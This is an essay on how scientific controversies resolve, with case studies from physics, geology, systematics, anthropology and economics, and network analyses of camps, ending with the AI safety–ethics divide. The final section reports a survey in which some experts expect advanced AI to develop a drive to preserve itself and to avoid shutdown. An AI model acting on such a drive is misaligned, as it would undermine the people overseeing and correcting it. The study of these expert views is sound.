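
### When the instrument is in dispute

Evidence can end a feud only if both sides trust the instrument that produces it. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which they did not. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity. He used large aluminium bars, which he expected to shake very slightly when a wave passed. Other physicists built their own bars, and most found no waves.

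Collins thought these failures could not settle the matter by themselves. Physicists judge whether a detector works by whether it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether strong gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, and physicists need a working detector to find that out. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. It causes no trouble in ordinary laboratory work. A student whose thermometer reads 80°C in boiling water at sea level blames the thermometer, because everybody already knows what a working one should show.

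He also observed that very few people could break the circle. He called them the core set, the specialists whose work and judgement settle a controversy. Other scientists mostly learn the outcome afterwards, when it sounds much more certain than it did to those who reached it.

Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, says the dispute over Weber's early findings ended around 1975, though never for Weber and his supporters. A physicist who saw no gravitational waves could conclude that there were none or that he had built a poor detector. Collins says that most results were ambivalent in this way until Richard Garwin published a flatly negative interpretation, which seemed to prompt others to do the same. On this account, the dispute ended partly because physicists were willing to speak bluntly, though people usually credit the data.

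The philosopher Allan Franklin re-examined the episode in the 1990s and gave the evidence more credit. Weber had reported that his detector and another group's had registered disturbances at the same moments, but the two groups had recorded time differently, and the events were actually about four hours apart. Critics also found an error in one of Weber's computer programs. Physicists tested their bars by feeding in artificial pulses of known strength. Collins replied that such a test helps only if real waves resemble the pulses.

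Franklin has the stronger argument about Weber's claim. The mistake about time showed that Weber's method could find coincidences that no wave could have caused, and people could see this without first deciding whether the waves existed. (Physicists did detect gravitational waves in 2015 with a different kind of instrument, but the waves were far too weak for Weber's bars to detect.) Collins is still right that somebody had to say in print that the claim had failed, and that a regress is a real danger wherever the two sides cannot find a check that doesn't depend on the answer to the disputed question.

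### The Devonian controversy

Geology in the 1830s was a new science with strong personalities. Martin Rudwick, a palaeontologist who became a historian, reconstructed the geologists' most important quarrel in *The Great Devonian Controversy* (1985). He had so many of their letters and notebooks that he could follow changes of opinion month by month, and at some points day by day.

Geologists worked out the relative ages of rocks from fossils, assuming that layers with the same fossils were the same age everywhere. In 1834 Henry De la Beche, who was mapping Devon for the government, reported that rocks he took for Greywacke, a formation much older than the coal-bearing rocks, contained fossil plants of the kind found with coal. If he was right, fossils were a poorer guide to age than geologists had thought. Roderick Murchison, whose own work on old rocks depended on fossils, insisted that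 De la Beche had misread the order of the layers. He thought the plants came from ordinary coal-age rocks that lay on top of the Greywacke and had formed long after it. De la Beche earned his living as a surveyor, so the accusation threatened his job as well as hurting his pride.

At first, most leading geologists were close to De la Beche's view, and a minority supported Murchison. De la Beche later came to accept that the rocks with the plants lay at the top of the sequence, and Murchison that there was no gap beneath them. Both sides then had to explain why the rocks below the plants in Devon looked nothing like the Old Red Sandstone, the formation below the coal-bearing rocks elsewhere in Britain. The Old Red Sandstone contained fossil fish, while the Devon rocks contained corals and shells.

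In 1839 Murchison and his colleague Adam Sedgwick proposed that the Old Red Sandstone and the Devon rocks were the same age but had formed in different conditions. They named the period Devonian. Murchison then travelled to Russia, where he found fish like those of the Old Red Sandstone and shells like those of Devon in the same rocks.

By the early 1840s nearly all of the core set, about a dozen men, had accepted the new period. Two marginal figures held out, and they disagreed with each other. Rudwick stresses that neither side had foreseen this solution. It combined part of each original position with a claim about the Old Red Sandstone that nobody had been defending in 1834, so it was not a compromise. A history based on Murchison's account would have described the outcome as his victory.

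The specialists spent several years between the opening positions and the consensus holding a confusing variety of views and changing them often. This was a better sign than two steady camps would have been, because it meant that the geologists were responding to each other's objections, though an observer in 1837 might well have thought that the subject was falling apart.

The geologists in the Devonian controversy had some advantages that Weber's critics lacked. Both sides agreed that the order of the rock layers showed their order in time. Anyone who doubted a report could go to Devon and look, and geologists could find new evidence elsewhere. Rudwick says historians would need many such case studies before they could say how core sets generally reach agreement. An unusual number of the participants' papers survive, perhaps because the successful outcome made them famous. Feuds that faded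 without a resolution probably left fewer papers and attracted fewer historians.

### Rival schools in systematics

The biologists who classify living things, known as systematists, fought a longer and ruder battle among three schools from the 1950s to the 1980s. Evolutionary systematists such as Ernst Mayr used expert judgement to balance an organism's ancestry with how much it had changed. Pheneticists such as Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath left ancestry out and measured overall similarity, by computer if possible. Cladists followed the German entomologist Willi Hennig, who accepted only groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants.

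Crocodiles show how the schools differed. They look and live more like lizards than birds, but they share a more recent ancestor with birds. Mayr put crocodiles with lizards among the reptiles and gave birds their own class because birds had changed so much. A pheneticist might well also group crocodiles with lizards, because the two are similar. A cladist groups crocodiles with birds and rejects any group of reptiles that excludes birds. New facts about crocodiles could not settle the dispute, because the schools disagreed about what a classification is for.

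For *Science as a Process* (1988), David Hull interviewed members of the schools, went to their meetings and studied referees' reports for *Systematic Zoology*, the journal where they did much of their fighting. He argued that rivals look for errors friends would miss, and also that factions protect new ideas. A scientist with an unpopular proposal needs a few allies to use it, improve it and cite it before hostile critics attack it. Scientists get credit only when other people use their results, so the selfish wish for credit pushes them to produce work that others can rely on.

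The pheneticists attacked Mayr's school for relying on intuition and demanded explicit procedures that anyone could repeat. The cladists rejected the pheneticists' view of classification but adopted explicit procedures too, and some of them wrote computer programs. Most systematists now follow Hennig in grouping organisms by ancestry and use the kind of explicit numerical methods that Sokal and Sneath wanted.

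Hull's critics have doubted that the fighting was responsible for the field's progress. In *Sociology, Selection, and Success* (1990), the botanist Michael Donoghue questioned Hull's explanation of why cladistics won. Hull had no comparison group. Systematists might have reached the same methods sooner if they had been more polite, since computers became cheaper and DNA sequences became available regardless of the feud. Hull was also an insider who had argued about classification himself and served as president of the society that published the journal.

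A doctoral thesis by Ross (2025) reaches a conclusion similar to Hull's from a different case. Ross studied the evolutionary synthesis of about 1920 to 1950, in which biologists combined genetics with Darwin's theory, and argues that a science's success depends on friction between approaches together with an effort to find the truth, not just on having many approaches. The second condition is important for judging feuds because rivals who care only about winning may produce plenty of friction without learning anything.

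The feud in systematics produced a body of shared methods, but it also caused a partial schism that outlived the original quarrel and that Hull's account tends to understate. The cladists founded their own society, named after Hennig, in 1980, and soon had their own journal, *Cladistics*. Other biologists later began to reconstruct family trees with statistical models of how genes change, while many in the society preferred parsimony, the rule of choosing the tree that requires the fewest changes. In 2016 an editorial in *Cladistics* told authors to use parsimony or defend any departure from it on philosophical grounds, and biologists ridiculed it online.

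### Two professions divided

In 2000, disputes began within two American professions over how their members worked, and they ended differently. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow compared them in the journal *Theory and Society* in 2008.

Anthropologists fought over *Darkness in El Dorado*, a book in which the journalist Patrick Tierney accused Napoleon Chagnon, a well-known anthropologist, and the geneticist James Neel of harming the Yanomami, an indigenous people of the Amazon. Before it came out, two anthropologists who had long criticised Chagnon wrote to the leaders of the American Anthropological Association about the book's charges, and their e-mail spread across the internet. Medical experts rejected the most serious charge, that Neel's vaccinations might have spread measles. The association set up a task force anyway, and called its work an "inquiry" because members had disputed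 the association's right to investigate a colleague's ethics.

Political scientists fought over their leading journal. In an anonymous e-mail, a writer using the name "Mr. Perestroika" complained that the *American Political Science Review* and the association behind it had little room for anything except statistics and mathematical models. More than 200 political scientists signed an open letter. A later count by other researchers showed that mathematical modelling had grown much less than the critics supposed, but that the journal did lean heavily towards statistical work.

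Tarrow found polarisation in the first case and partial convergence, with modest reforms, in the second. To explain the polarisation, he drew on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who had described how two groups can drive each other apart when each reacts to the other's reactions. The Chagnon affair also reopened an old division. Chagnon explained violence among the Yanomami partly by evolution, and many of his critics distrusted biological explanations of human behaviour. Anthropologists told Tarrow that the quarrel reminded them of earlier ones about colleagues who had worked with the CIA during the Vietnam War and about whether Margaret Mead had got Samoa wrong. He called the division "fractal", meaning that the same split recurs within one dispute after another. It was therefore easy to guess someone's side in the new quarrel from their side in the old ones.

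In political science, several things worked against a similar split. The rebels ran an e-mail list open to anyone, including defenders of the mainstream, and the journal's incoming editor wrote to it in 2001 to explain his plans. The movement also shifted from the national association to individual departments, which Tarrow calls a shift in scale. There, people argued about graduate training and promotions that depended on a few journals. The association started a second journal with a broader range, and the original one published a somewhat wider mix of work. Some of Tarrow's correspondents told him that younger political scientists were combining methods their elders had treated as rivals, though he had no figures for this.

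What each side was disputing seems to matter as much as any of these differences. The political scientists were asking for things that an editor or a committee could grant in part, such as space in a journal. The anthropologists had to decide whether named people had done something terrible, and they couldn't compromise on that. In 2005 they voted to withdraw their association's acceptance of the task force's report, and in 2013 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins resigned from the National Academy of Sciences, partly because it had elected Chagnon. By then the original accusation about measles had been discredited for more than a decade.

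Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Tarrow was also a political scientist describing his own profession's success, though he was modest about its extent.

### One funeral at a time

In several of these feuds, someone never gave in. The physicist Max Planck thought this was normal. In a remark usually shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time," he wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents are convinced.

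In 1978, Hull and two colleagues tested Planck's saying that new theories win because their opponents die. They looked at how British scientists responded to Darwin's theory of evolution. Older scientists were slower to accept it, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it, and most of the scientists in the sample changed their minds within ten years. Planck's saying does not fit that case very well.

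In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens to a field when its leading scientist dies early. They began with nearly 13,000 eminent American life scientists, chosen by measures such as large grants, heavily cited papers and prizes, and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They then used the software that suggests related articles in PubMed, a medical database, to find other papers on the same subject as each paper these scientists had written. This gave them many small fields, defined by subject rather than by who cited or worked with whom.

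A field may grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to a star's death, so they also followed similar fields in which a comparable star was still alive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers by outsiders rose by 12% in the fields that lost a star and by 4% in the others over the same years. Dividing 1.12 by 1.04 gives about 1.08, so the estimated effect of the death would be a rise of about 8%. This comparison works only if the two groups of fields would otherwise have developed alike, which is plausible because early deaths are largely unrelated to the state of a field.

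After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published about a fifth less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of their authors were new to the field, so the death brought in outsiders more than it freed the star's existing rivals to publish.

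Azoulay and his colleagues then looked for gatekeeping. Few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so most probably had not been blocking newcomers directly. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own field. Gatekeeping by the stars' collaborators looked more important, since fewer newcomers entered fields where surviving collaborators controlled grants or journals, or where researchers were closely tied to one another. A camp can therefore keep outsiders away after its leader dies, even if nobody rejects a paper unfairly.

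This evidence is better than an anecdote, but it supports less than the saying claims. An 8% rise is modest. Most of the 452 scientists were not known to have been in a feud, and the study did not measure whether anybody changed their mind or whether the newcomers' ideas were true. Highly cited papers are usually valuable, but papers can also be cited because their topic is fashionable. The study found that leading scientists discourage entry to their fields. It did not establish whether feuds end sooner without them, and a field that expects decisive events within a few years may not have time to find out.

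### Analysts who get drawn in

All these histories depend on someone who watched a dispute or read its papers, and Brian Martin has warned that such observers can be drawn into the dispute themselves. He, Pam Scott and Evelleen Richards argue that this is almost unavoidable when the dispute is still going on.

Richards meant to be neutral when she studied the chemist Linus Pauling's claim that very large doses of vitamin C help against cancer. Pauling's institute gave her an office, a photocopier and free access to its files, while the editor of the journal that had published two negative trials was too busy to see her. The director of the National Cancer Institute sent a stand-in for an hour. As Scott and colleagues point out, this left her with lopsided evidence, though it did not simply favour Pauling. She could examine the private motives of the vitamin's supporters, but had to rely largely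 on their opponents' public statements. By the end, Pauling was citing her in his lectures and she was objecting to a draft government report on the treatment.

Martin's fluoridation study remained as one-sided as his first letters had been. When he asked for comments on his book manuscript, all three opponents he approached replied, but only four of twelve supporters did. One supporter had said in an interview with Martin that he already knew what the study would conclude.

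The three authors conclude that treating both sides alike almost always helps the side with less scientific standing. The weaker side gains from being taken seriously, so it welcomes the analyst, while the stronger side sees a threat and withdraws. Collins had the same experience when parapsychologists praised a study he had meant to be neutral. "Almost always" is a strong claim to rest mainly on three of their own cases, all of them about official experts and unofficial critics. They also mention a case in which the American Cancer Society, on the side of the authorities, used two sociologists' even-handed study of Laetrile.

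Their argument gives some reason to trust histories of finished feuds more than reports from ongoing ones. They write that historical subjects, "being dead, cannot bite back". The geologists Rudwick studied could not refuse him an interview or circulate his chapters to their allies, and he could read what both sides had written in private. Hull studied living people who could do both and who knew he was going to publish.

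## Citation, co-authorship and survey data on camps

Counting citations or joint papers requires no one's cooperation, so neither side can slant the evidence by refusing an interview. The counts also include researchers who never argue in public. But the analyst still has to decide what qualifies as a link between two people and who belongs to which group, and work out how many links would join the groups if there were no camps.

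### How to measure a camp

Network researchers represent each scientist as a point and link two points if, for example, the scientists have written a paper together. They can also represent papers or universities as points and link them by citations. Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Modularity is that share minus the share expected by chance.

Suppose eight researchers form two groups of four, with five links inside each group and two between the groups. Ten of the twelve links are internal, so homophily is 83%. The level expected by chance is the share of links that would be internal if every link were cut in the middle and the 24 loose ends were rejoined at random. Each group has 12 of the ends, ten from its internal links and two from the links to the other group. The chance that both ends of a new link belong to the same group is therefore about 25%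 for each group (a half times a half), or 50% in total. Modularity is the difference between the actual and expected shares, 0.83 − 0.50 = 0.33. If only six of the twelve links had been internal, three in each group, modularity would have been zero.

The general formula appears in *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024), which applies it to the papers of scientists and their mentors:

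Q = (1/2m) × Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m] × δ(c_i, c_j)

Here m is the number of links, and A_ij is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Since i has k_i links and j has k_j, we would expect roughly k_i k_j / 2m links between them by chance. The last term is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so the sum includes only pairs within a group.

Homophily can mislead unless the share expected by chance is subtracted. If one group had nine tenths of all the link ends, chance would make 82% of the links internal (0.9² + 0.1²). Homophily of 83%, which indicates a strong division in the invented example, would then indicate almost no division.

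Modularity also depends on the number of groups. Two groups that never work together have a modularity of at most 0.5, while ten equal groups with no links between them reach 0.9. A very high figure therefore points to many small communities, and two hostile camps alone could not produce it. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* raises this problem for research on HIV and AIDS, where modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008. The rise might mean that old specialties had drifted apart or that there were more specialties.

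In the invented example, somebody already knew who belonged to which group. When nobody knows, analysts usually have a program try many groupings and keep the one with the highest modularity. This search will find groups even in a random network. *Evaluating a European knowledge hub on climate change in agriculture* reports that the modularity of a network of authors fell from 0.85 in 2008–2010 to 0.76 in 2012–2014, while random networks scored between 0.20 and 0.27. Both of the network's scores are well above the random range, so the authors did work in clusters, but an analyst who expected chance to give zero would have found clusters in the random networks too.

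The groups that a program finds are often just topics. In *Exploration of an Interdisciplinary Scientific Landscape* (2017), a program divided about 107,000 papers into 29 communities with a modularity of 0.71, and the communities were subject areas. People who study different things have little reason to cite each other, whether or not they get on. Modularity can show that two groups are separate, but an analyst needs other evidence to call them opponents.

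### Whether divisions fade as scientists agree

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman (2010) used modularity to judge when scientists have come to treat a claim as a fact. They started from Bruno Latour's idea that an accepted claim becomes a "black box", which scientists use without re-examining it. While a claim is in dispute, the papers about it should form separate clusters, with most papers citing others in their own cluster. As scientists come to agree, these clusters should matter less to the network's overall structure, and modularity should fall.

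Shwed and Bearman first tested the method on two questions with known answers, whether smoking causes cancer (it does) and whether coffee does (it doesn't). The divisions faded as agreement formed. Shwed and Bearman then applied the method to two claims that people still disputed, that mobile phones cause cancer and that vaccines cause autism. Starting with settled questions was sensible because it gave them a baseline. But the cases are few, and all concern harm to human health, so the method might work less well on a question as loosely defined as how hard alignment will be.

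*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) summarises three patterns of research. Research on climate change followed a spiral, in which recent answers quickly led to new questions in new areas. Research on smoking in the 1950s was cyclical, as scientists kept returning to the same questions. Research on vaccines and autism was flat, because scientists were answering outside critics whose objections had no bearing on the science.

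The flat pattern shows that public controversy can be a badly misleading guide to disagreement within a field. Newspapers reported a fierce dispute over vaccines, but it was between scientists and people outside the field. In the spiral pattern, climate scientists settled one question and went on to disagree about the next, so an observer who only counted disagreements might have thought they were making no progress. This fits Marcelo Dascal's view that productive controversies spread.

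Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that Shwed and Bearman had treated every citation as a friendly link and a lack of citations as disagreement, even though some citations are attacks. Under that method, two camps that constantly cite each other to refute each other would look like one community, and Joseph Polchinski's careful critique of Lee Smolin would count as agreement about string theory. The critics wanted analysts to separate positive from negative citations.

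Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the clusters were for, and that the proposed remedy would defeat the purpose of the method. The remedy requires someone to decide which citations are negative, and in a technical dispute that person would need to be an expert. The expert would probably have a view on the dispute, so the analysis would no longer be independent of the two sides.

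Negative citations seem to be rare overall. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, mention an earlier study that classified more than 750,000 references in the *Journal of Immunology* and found about 2% of them negative. This helps Shwed and Bearman's case, but less than it might appear to, because hostile citations may be concentrated between camps. Suppose that 1,000 citations include 100 between camps and 20 hostile ones. If the hostile ones are spread evenly, only two of the 100 citations between camps are hostile, but if they are all aimed at the other camp, 20 are. A feud is probably closer to the second case, so the objection is strongest for the disputes that an outsider most wants to understand.

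Lamers and colleagues also found a partial way round the need for experts. They searched for phrases such as "no consensus" and "controversy" in sentences that cite other papers. They tried 65 search patterns and sampled about 50 sentences from each. Two coders decided whether each sampled sentence described a scientific disagreement. They did not know the sentence's author, field or paper title, which gave them little opportunity to favour a side. The coders agreed 85.5% of the time. The team kept the 23 patterns for which both coders had accepted at least 80% of the sentences.

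The 23 patterns used to detect disagreement matched 0.31% of the citing sentences in roughly four million articles from 2000 to 2015. The rate was 0.61% in the social sciences and humanities, 0.41% in biomedical and health research, 0.29% in the life and earth sciences, 0.15% in the physical sciences and engineering, and 0.06% in mathematics and computer science. Within these broad areas, disagreement was also relatively common in fields that study things nobody can inspect directly, such as the distant geological past. In the physical sciences, it fell from one citing sentence in 529 to one in 809 over the period.

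These rates are useful only for comparison, because the team chose its patterns to avoid false positives and so missed a great deal of real disagreement. The counts also include sentences that only report disagreement among other people. The tenfold gap between the social sciences and computing may partly reflect how politely researchers write or where they argue. Machine-learning researchers belong to the broad area with the lowest rate, and alignment researchers have many of their disputes on forums, so their journal articles probably understate how much they disagree.

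Lamers and colleagues found that being contradicted in print had little effect on a paper's later citations. In the year after another paper first cited it as part of a disagreement, a paper received about 98% of the citations otherwise expected. Citation counts are therefore a poor guide to who is losing an argument.

### The divide in economics

Economists had talked about freshwater and saltwater schools for decades before anyone measured how far apart they were. Önder and Terviö (2015), in *Is Economics a House Divided?*, analyzed citations in 91,635 articles published in 102 journals between 1990 and 2010. They split one unit equally among each article's references, so an article with 20 references, four of them to Harvard authors, gave Harvard 0.2 units. They excluded citations within a university because these would make any group containing that university look close-knit.

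They then took the 20 most influential departments and tried all 92,378 ways of splitting them into two groups of ten. The split with the fewest citations between groups, after adjusting for how often each department was cited overall, put Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley on one side and Chicago, Minnesota, Rochester and Carnegie Mellon on the other. The method used no information about the saltwater and freshwater schools, but it largely recovered them. It also put New York University and UCLA with the freshwater departments, so the division was not really geographic.

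Departments in the same half exchanged 13.67 units of citations on average, and departments in opposite halves exchanged 11.76. The first figure is 16.2% higher. From these averages one can work out that about 49% of the citations among the 20 departments crossed the divide. If economists had paid no attention to it, about 53% would have. (The figure is above half because a department has ten possible partners in the other half and only nine in its own.)

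The best of 92,378 splits will look impressive even if the citations follow no pattern. Önder and Terviö therefore made 10,000 artificial networks. They kept each department's average share of incoming citations, shuffled which other departments cited it unusually often or rarely, and searched each network for its own best split. None of the artificial networks of 20 departments was as strongly divided as the real one. For the top 16 departments, the real excess was 16.1%, while only 5% of the shuffled networks had an excess above 8.5%.

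The division is therefore real but modest. Önder and Terviö call it "very far from having two isolated schools of thought". When they used two other standard programs that could choose the number of groups, both produced a single group for the top 12 and the top 16 departments. The excess among the top 16 also fell, from 18.9% in the 1990s to 13.7% in 2001–2010. By the end, economists at Chicago cited saltwater departments more readily than the average economist did, but Chicago was still grouped with the other freshwater departments because they cited it so much.

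For each subject, Önder and Terviö looked at the four leading journals and the 16 most influential departments, and they found that the strength of the division varied a great deal.

| Subject | Extra citations within the same half | Shuffled networks with a division at least as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Econometrics | 40.8% | 0.0% |
| Macroeconomics | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Public economics | 31.7% | 2.7% |
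| Growth and development | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| International economics | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| Labour economics | 17.3% | 11.2% |
| Microeconomic theory | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| Industrial organisation | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| Finance | 2.8% | 19.1% |

Macroeconomics is among the most divided fields, as its history suggests. Econometrics, the study of statistical methods for economic data, is even more divided, though few people think of it as ideological. Its two groups also don't match the usual schools, since MIT and Harvard are on opposite sides. Önder and Terviö suggest that hiring and specialisation may explain such a case. Economists tend to cite their teachers and former colleagues, and Terviö had earlier found the same freshwater and saltwater division in where departments hire their new PhDs from. A group can therefore look like a camp in citation data because its members trained together, even if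 they have no quarrel with anyone.

Citations in finance also suggest less division than you might expect from the bitter fight between Paul Krugman and John Cochrane over the theory that financial markets are efficient. *Freshwater, Saltwater, and Deepwater* (Wójcik, Kreston and McGill, 2012) tracks citations from 1965 to 2010 of three leading papers on that theory and three on behavioural finance, which studies how investors depart from rational behaviour. The efficient-market theory came from Chicago, but saltwater economists cited it heavily from the beginning, and freshwater economists seem to have been open to behavioural finance. Wójcik and colleagues take this as evidence against Krugman's claim that the two schools had never really converged.

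The citations alone don't justify that conclusion, because a saltwater economist might cite an efficient-market paper to attack it. The three geographers also found many articles that freshwater and saltwater economists wrote together, which is better evidence. Krugman may still be right about macroeconomics, where the citation data do show a division.

Surveys measure what economists believe, which citation and co-authorship data do not. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) used a panel assembled by the University of Chicago's business school, with equal numbers of economists from seven leading departments. Each week the members received a statement about economic policy and said whether they agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Across 80 statements, only 6% of answers directly opposed the majority position on the statement, and on 32 statements nobody opposed it.

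Gordon and Dahl then compared every pair of panel members to see whether people with something in common gave similar answers. Economists from the same department, or with PhDs from the same university, were no more likely to agree than others. Some individuals dissented more often than others, but they didn't dissent together. Gordon and Dahl called the differences "idiosyncratic". Where people got their PhDs did seem to affect how sure they were. Compared with panel members with PhDs from Berkeley, those with PhDs from Chicago rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher on a scale from one to ten, and those with PhDs from MIT about 1.3 points higher.

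The amount of existing research affected panelists' answers much more than where they had trained. Statements with a large academic literature drew about 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" answers and 8 points fewer dissenting ones than statements with none. The panel was most divided over whether cheap natural gas from fracking would boost American exports, a question that has little to do with party loyalty. This supports the hopeful view that economists disagree mainly where evidence is thin.

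Gordon and Dahl's definition of consensus is generous, however. On whether the Federal Reserve's new policies of 2011 would add at least 1% to growth, 41% of the panel were uncertain and 54% disagreed. They count this as consensus because nobody agreed with the statement. When they counted every answer that differed from the most common one as dissent, the share of dissent rose from 6% to 30%. The panel was also small, with about 35 answers per statement, or roughly five from each department, so they could easily have missed a weak tendency for colleagues to agree.

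The panel answered questions about many kinds of policy, while the citation divide is strongest in a few subjects. Olivier Blanchard's later survey found that macroeconomists still disagree about what causes recessions, and economists could divide into camps on that question but not on trade or taxes. Still, anyone who inferred from the citation data that freshwater and saltwater economists would give a government opposite advice would mostly have been wrong.

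### AI safety and AI ethics

The best-measured division near alignment is between AI safety and AI ethics. Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI systems already cause, such as hiring software that discriminates against women, and tend to blame the institutions that build and use the systems as much as the systems themselves. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller describe the quarrel in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. People on the ethics side complain that speculation about extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now, while those on the safety side complain that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on.

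AI ethicists and safety researchers have a fair amount in common. Ethicists want AI systems to be transparent to the people they affect, and safety researchers want to understand how those systems work internally, so both need ways to find out why a system did what it did. Both also worry about how people can supervise systems they don't fully understand. Roytburg and Miller argue that the two groups nevertheless work apart, and they set out to measure the separation.

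One study collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in twelve conference series on machine learning, language technology, and AI ethics or security. It kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. The study classified authors in the same way, by adding up their papers.

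Among authors with at least two papers, homophily was 83.1%. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with other ethics researchers. These three percentages are exactly consistent if links to mixed authors are excluded. In that case, about 51% of the links would be internal by chance, and modularity is about 0.33, almost the same as in the invented network of eight people. For comparison, about 51% of the citations in economics stayed within the same half, against 47% by chance. Citations and joint papers differ, since people cite far more colleagues than they write with, but the gap between safety and ethics is clearly larger.

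However, the calculation then leaves out mixed authors, the largest group. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 27.0% were pure safety, 22.0% were pure ethics and 51.0% were mixed, meaning they had used both vocabularies. This is hard to reconcile with the "schism" that Roytburg and Miller report. Mixed authors may not connect the two fields, though. A safety researcher who once used the word "transparency" would count as mixed, and the more papers someone writes, the more likely this is to happen by accident.

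The keywords are also too broad. The safety list includes "interpretability", "validation" and "out-of-distribution", which are common terms throughout machine learning, so someone who makes image recognition more reliable in bad weather might count as a safety researcher without ever having thought about extinction. The ethics list includes "copyright" and "deepfakes". The two groups are therefore closer to topics than to camps, and different topics usually have different authors. To show that the gap was unusual, Roytburg and Miller would have needed to measure the homophily of two neighbouring topics whose researchers aren't feuding, such as translation and speech recognition.

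Roytburg and Miller also claim that contact between the groups depends on very few people. They found that 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains connecting a safety researcher to an ethics researcher ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. In most co-authorship networks a few prolific people connect everybody else, so this figure alone doesn't show that contact between the groups is unusually fragile. Roytburg and Miller allowed for this in two ways. They randomly reassigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" without changing the network, and they randomly rewired the links while keeping the number each author had.

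| Share of chains that run through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains, so most of the concentration is unrelated to safety and ethics. When leading authors were removed, the share carried by the top 5% fell by about as much with shuffled labels as in the real network, and by considerably more with rewired links. These figures don't support Roytburg and Miller's claim that connections collapse much faster in the real network than in the artificial ones. Removing the 400 best-connected people did make the groups more separate by another measure, raising homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%.

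Co-authorship distances suggest a mild division between safety and ethics researchers. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher. With random labels, the figure would have been 21.5%. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers were slightly closer on average to safety researchers than to each other, partly because safety researchers are better connected in general. Within seven links, the difference between same-group and cross-group pairs was too small to distinguish from chance.

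The safety and ethics researchers in this study also share institutions. About three quarters of the 6,442 papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language, where both groups submit work, and only about a fifth came from the two conferences devoted to ethics and society. So there is good evidence that the groups seldom write papers together, but much weaker evidence that they have stopped sharing standards.

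Roytburg and Miller left out preprints (papers posted online before or instead of peer review) with good reason, since including them would have meant counting many papers twice. But much alignment research appears only as preprints, company reports or forum posts, and the people who fight over takeoff or a ban on superintelligence are well represented there. The division between safety and ethics may be deeper among those people than among conference authors, or the count may miss the most committed safety researchers altogether. Roytburg and Miller have since published their code and data, so a sceptic can at least try different keywords.

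### What AI experts believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked people for their views instead of inferring them from their co-authors. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from one to five.

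Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving one, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

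Field's correlations don't show that the experts fall into two groups. Field connected two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak, since one answer then accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Similar correlations would appear if the experts ranged from very relaxed to very worried, with most somewhere in the middle. To show that there were two camps, Field would have had to show that few respondents mixed the two views. Respondents also broadly agreed on some points. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time.

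Field suspects that sceptics are often people who have not encountered the arguments. 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being shut down. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate the risks (the correlation was −0.23). Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

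But worry might also come first, since people already concerned about catastrophe have more reason to read about it. Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. Respondents read one of four short passages chosen at random, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Few changed their answers much, whichever passage they read. Field takes this as a sign of settled worldviews, but the evidence for that is also weak, because only 87 people completed this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading is little exposure.

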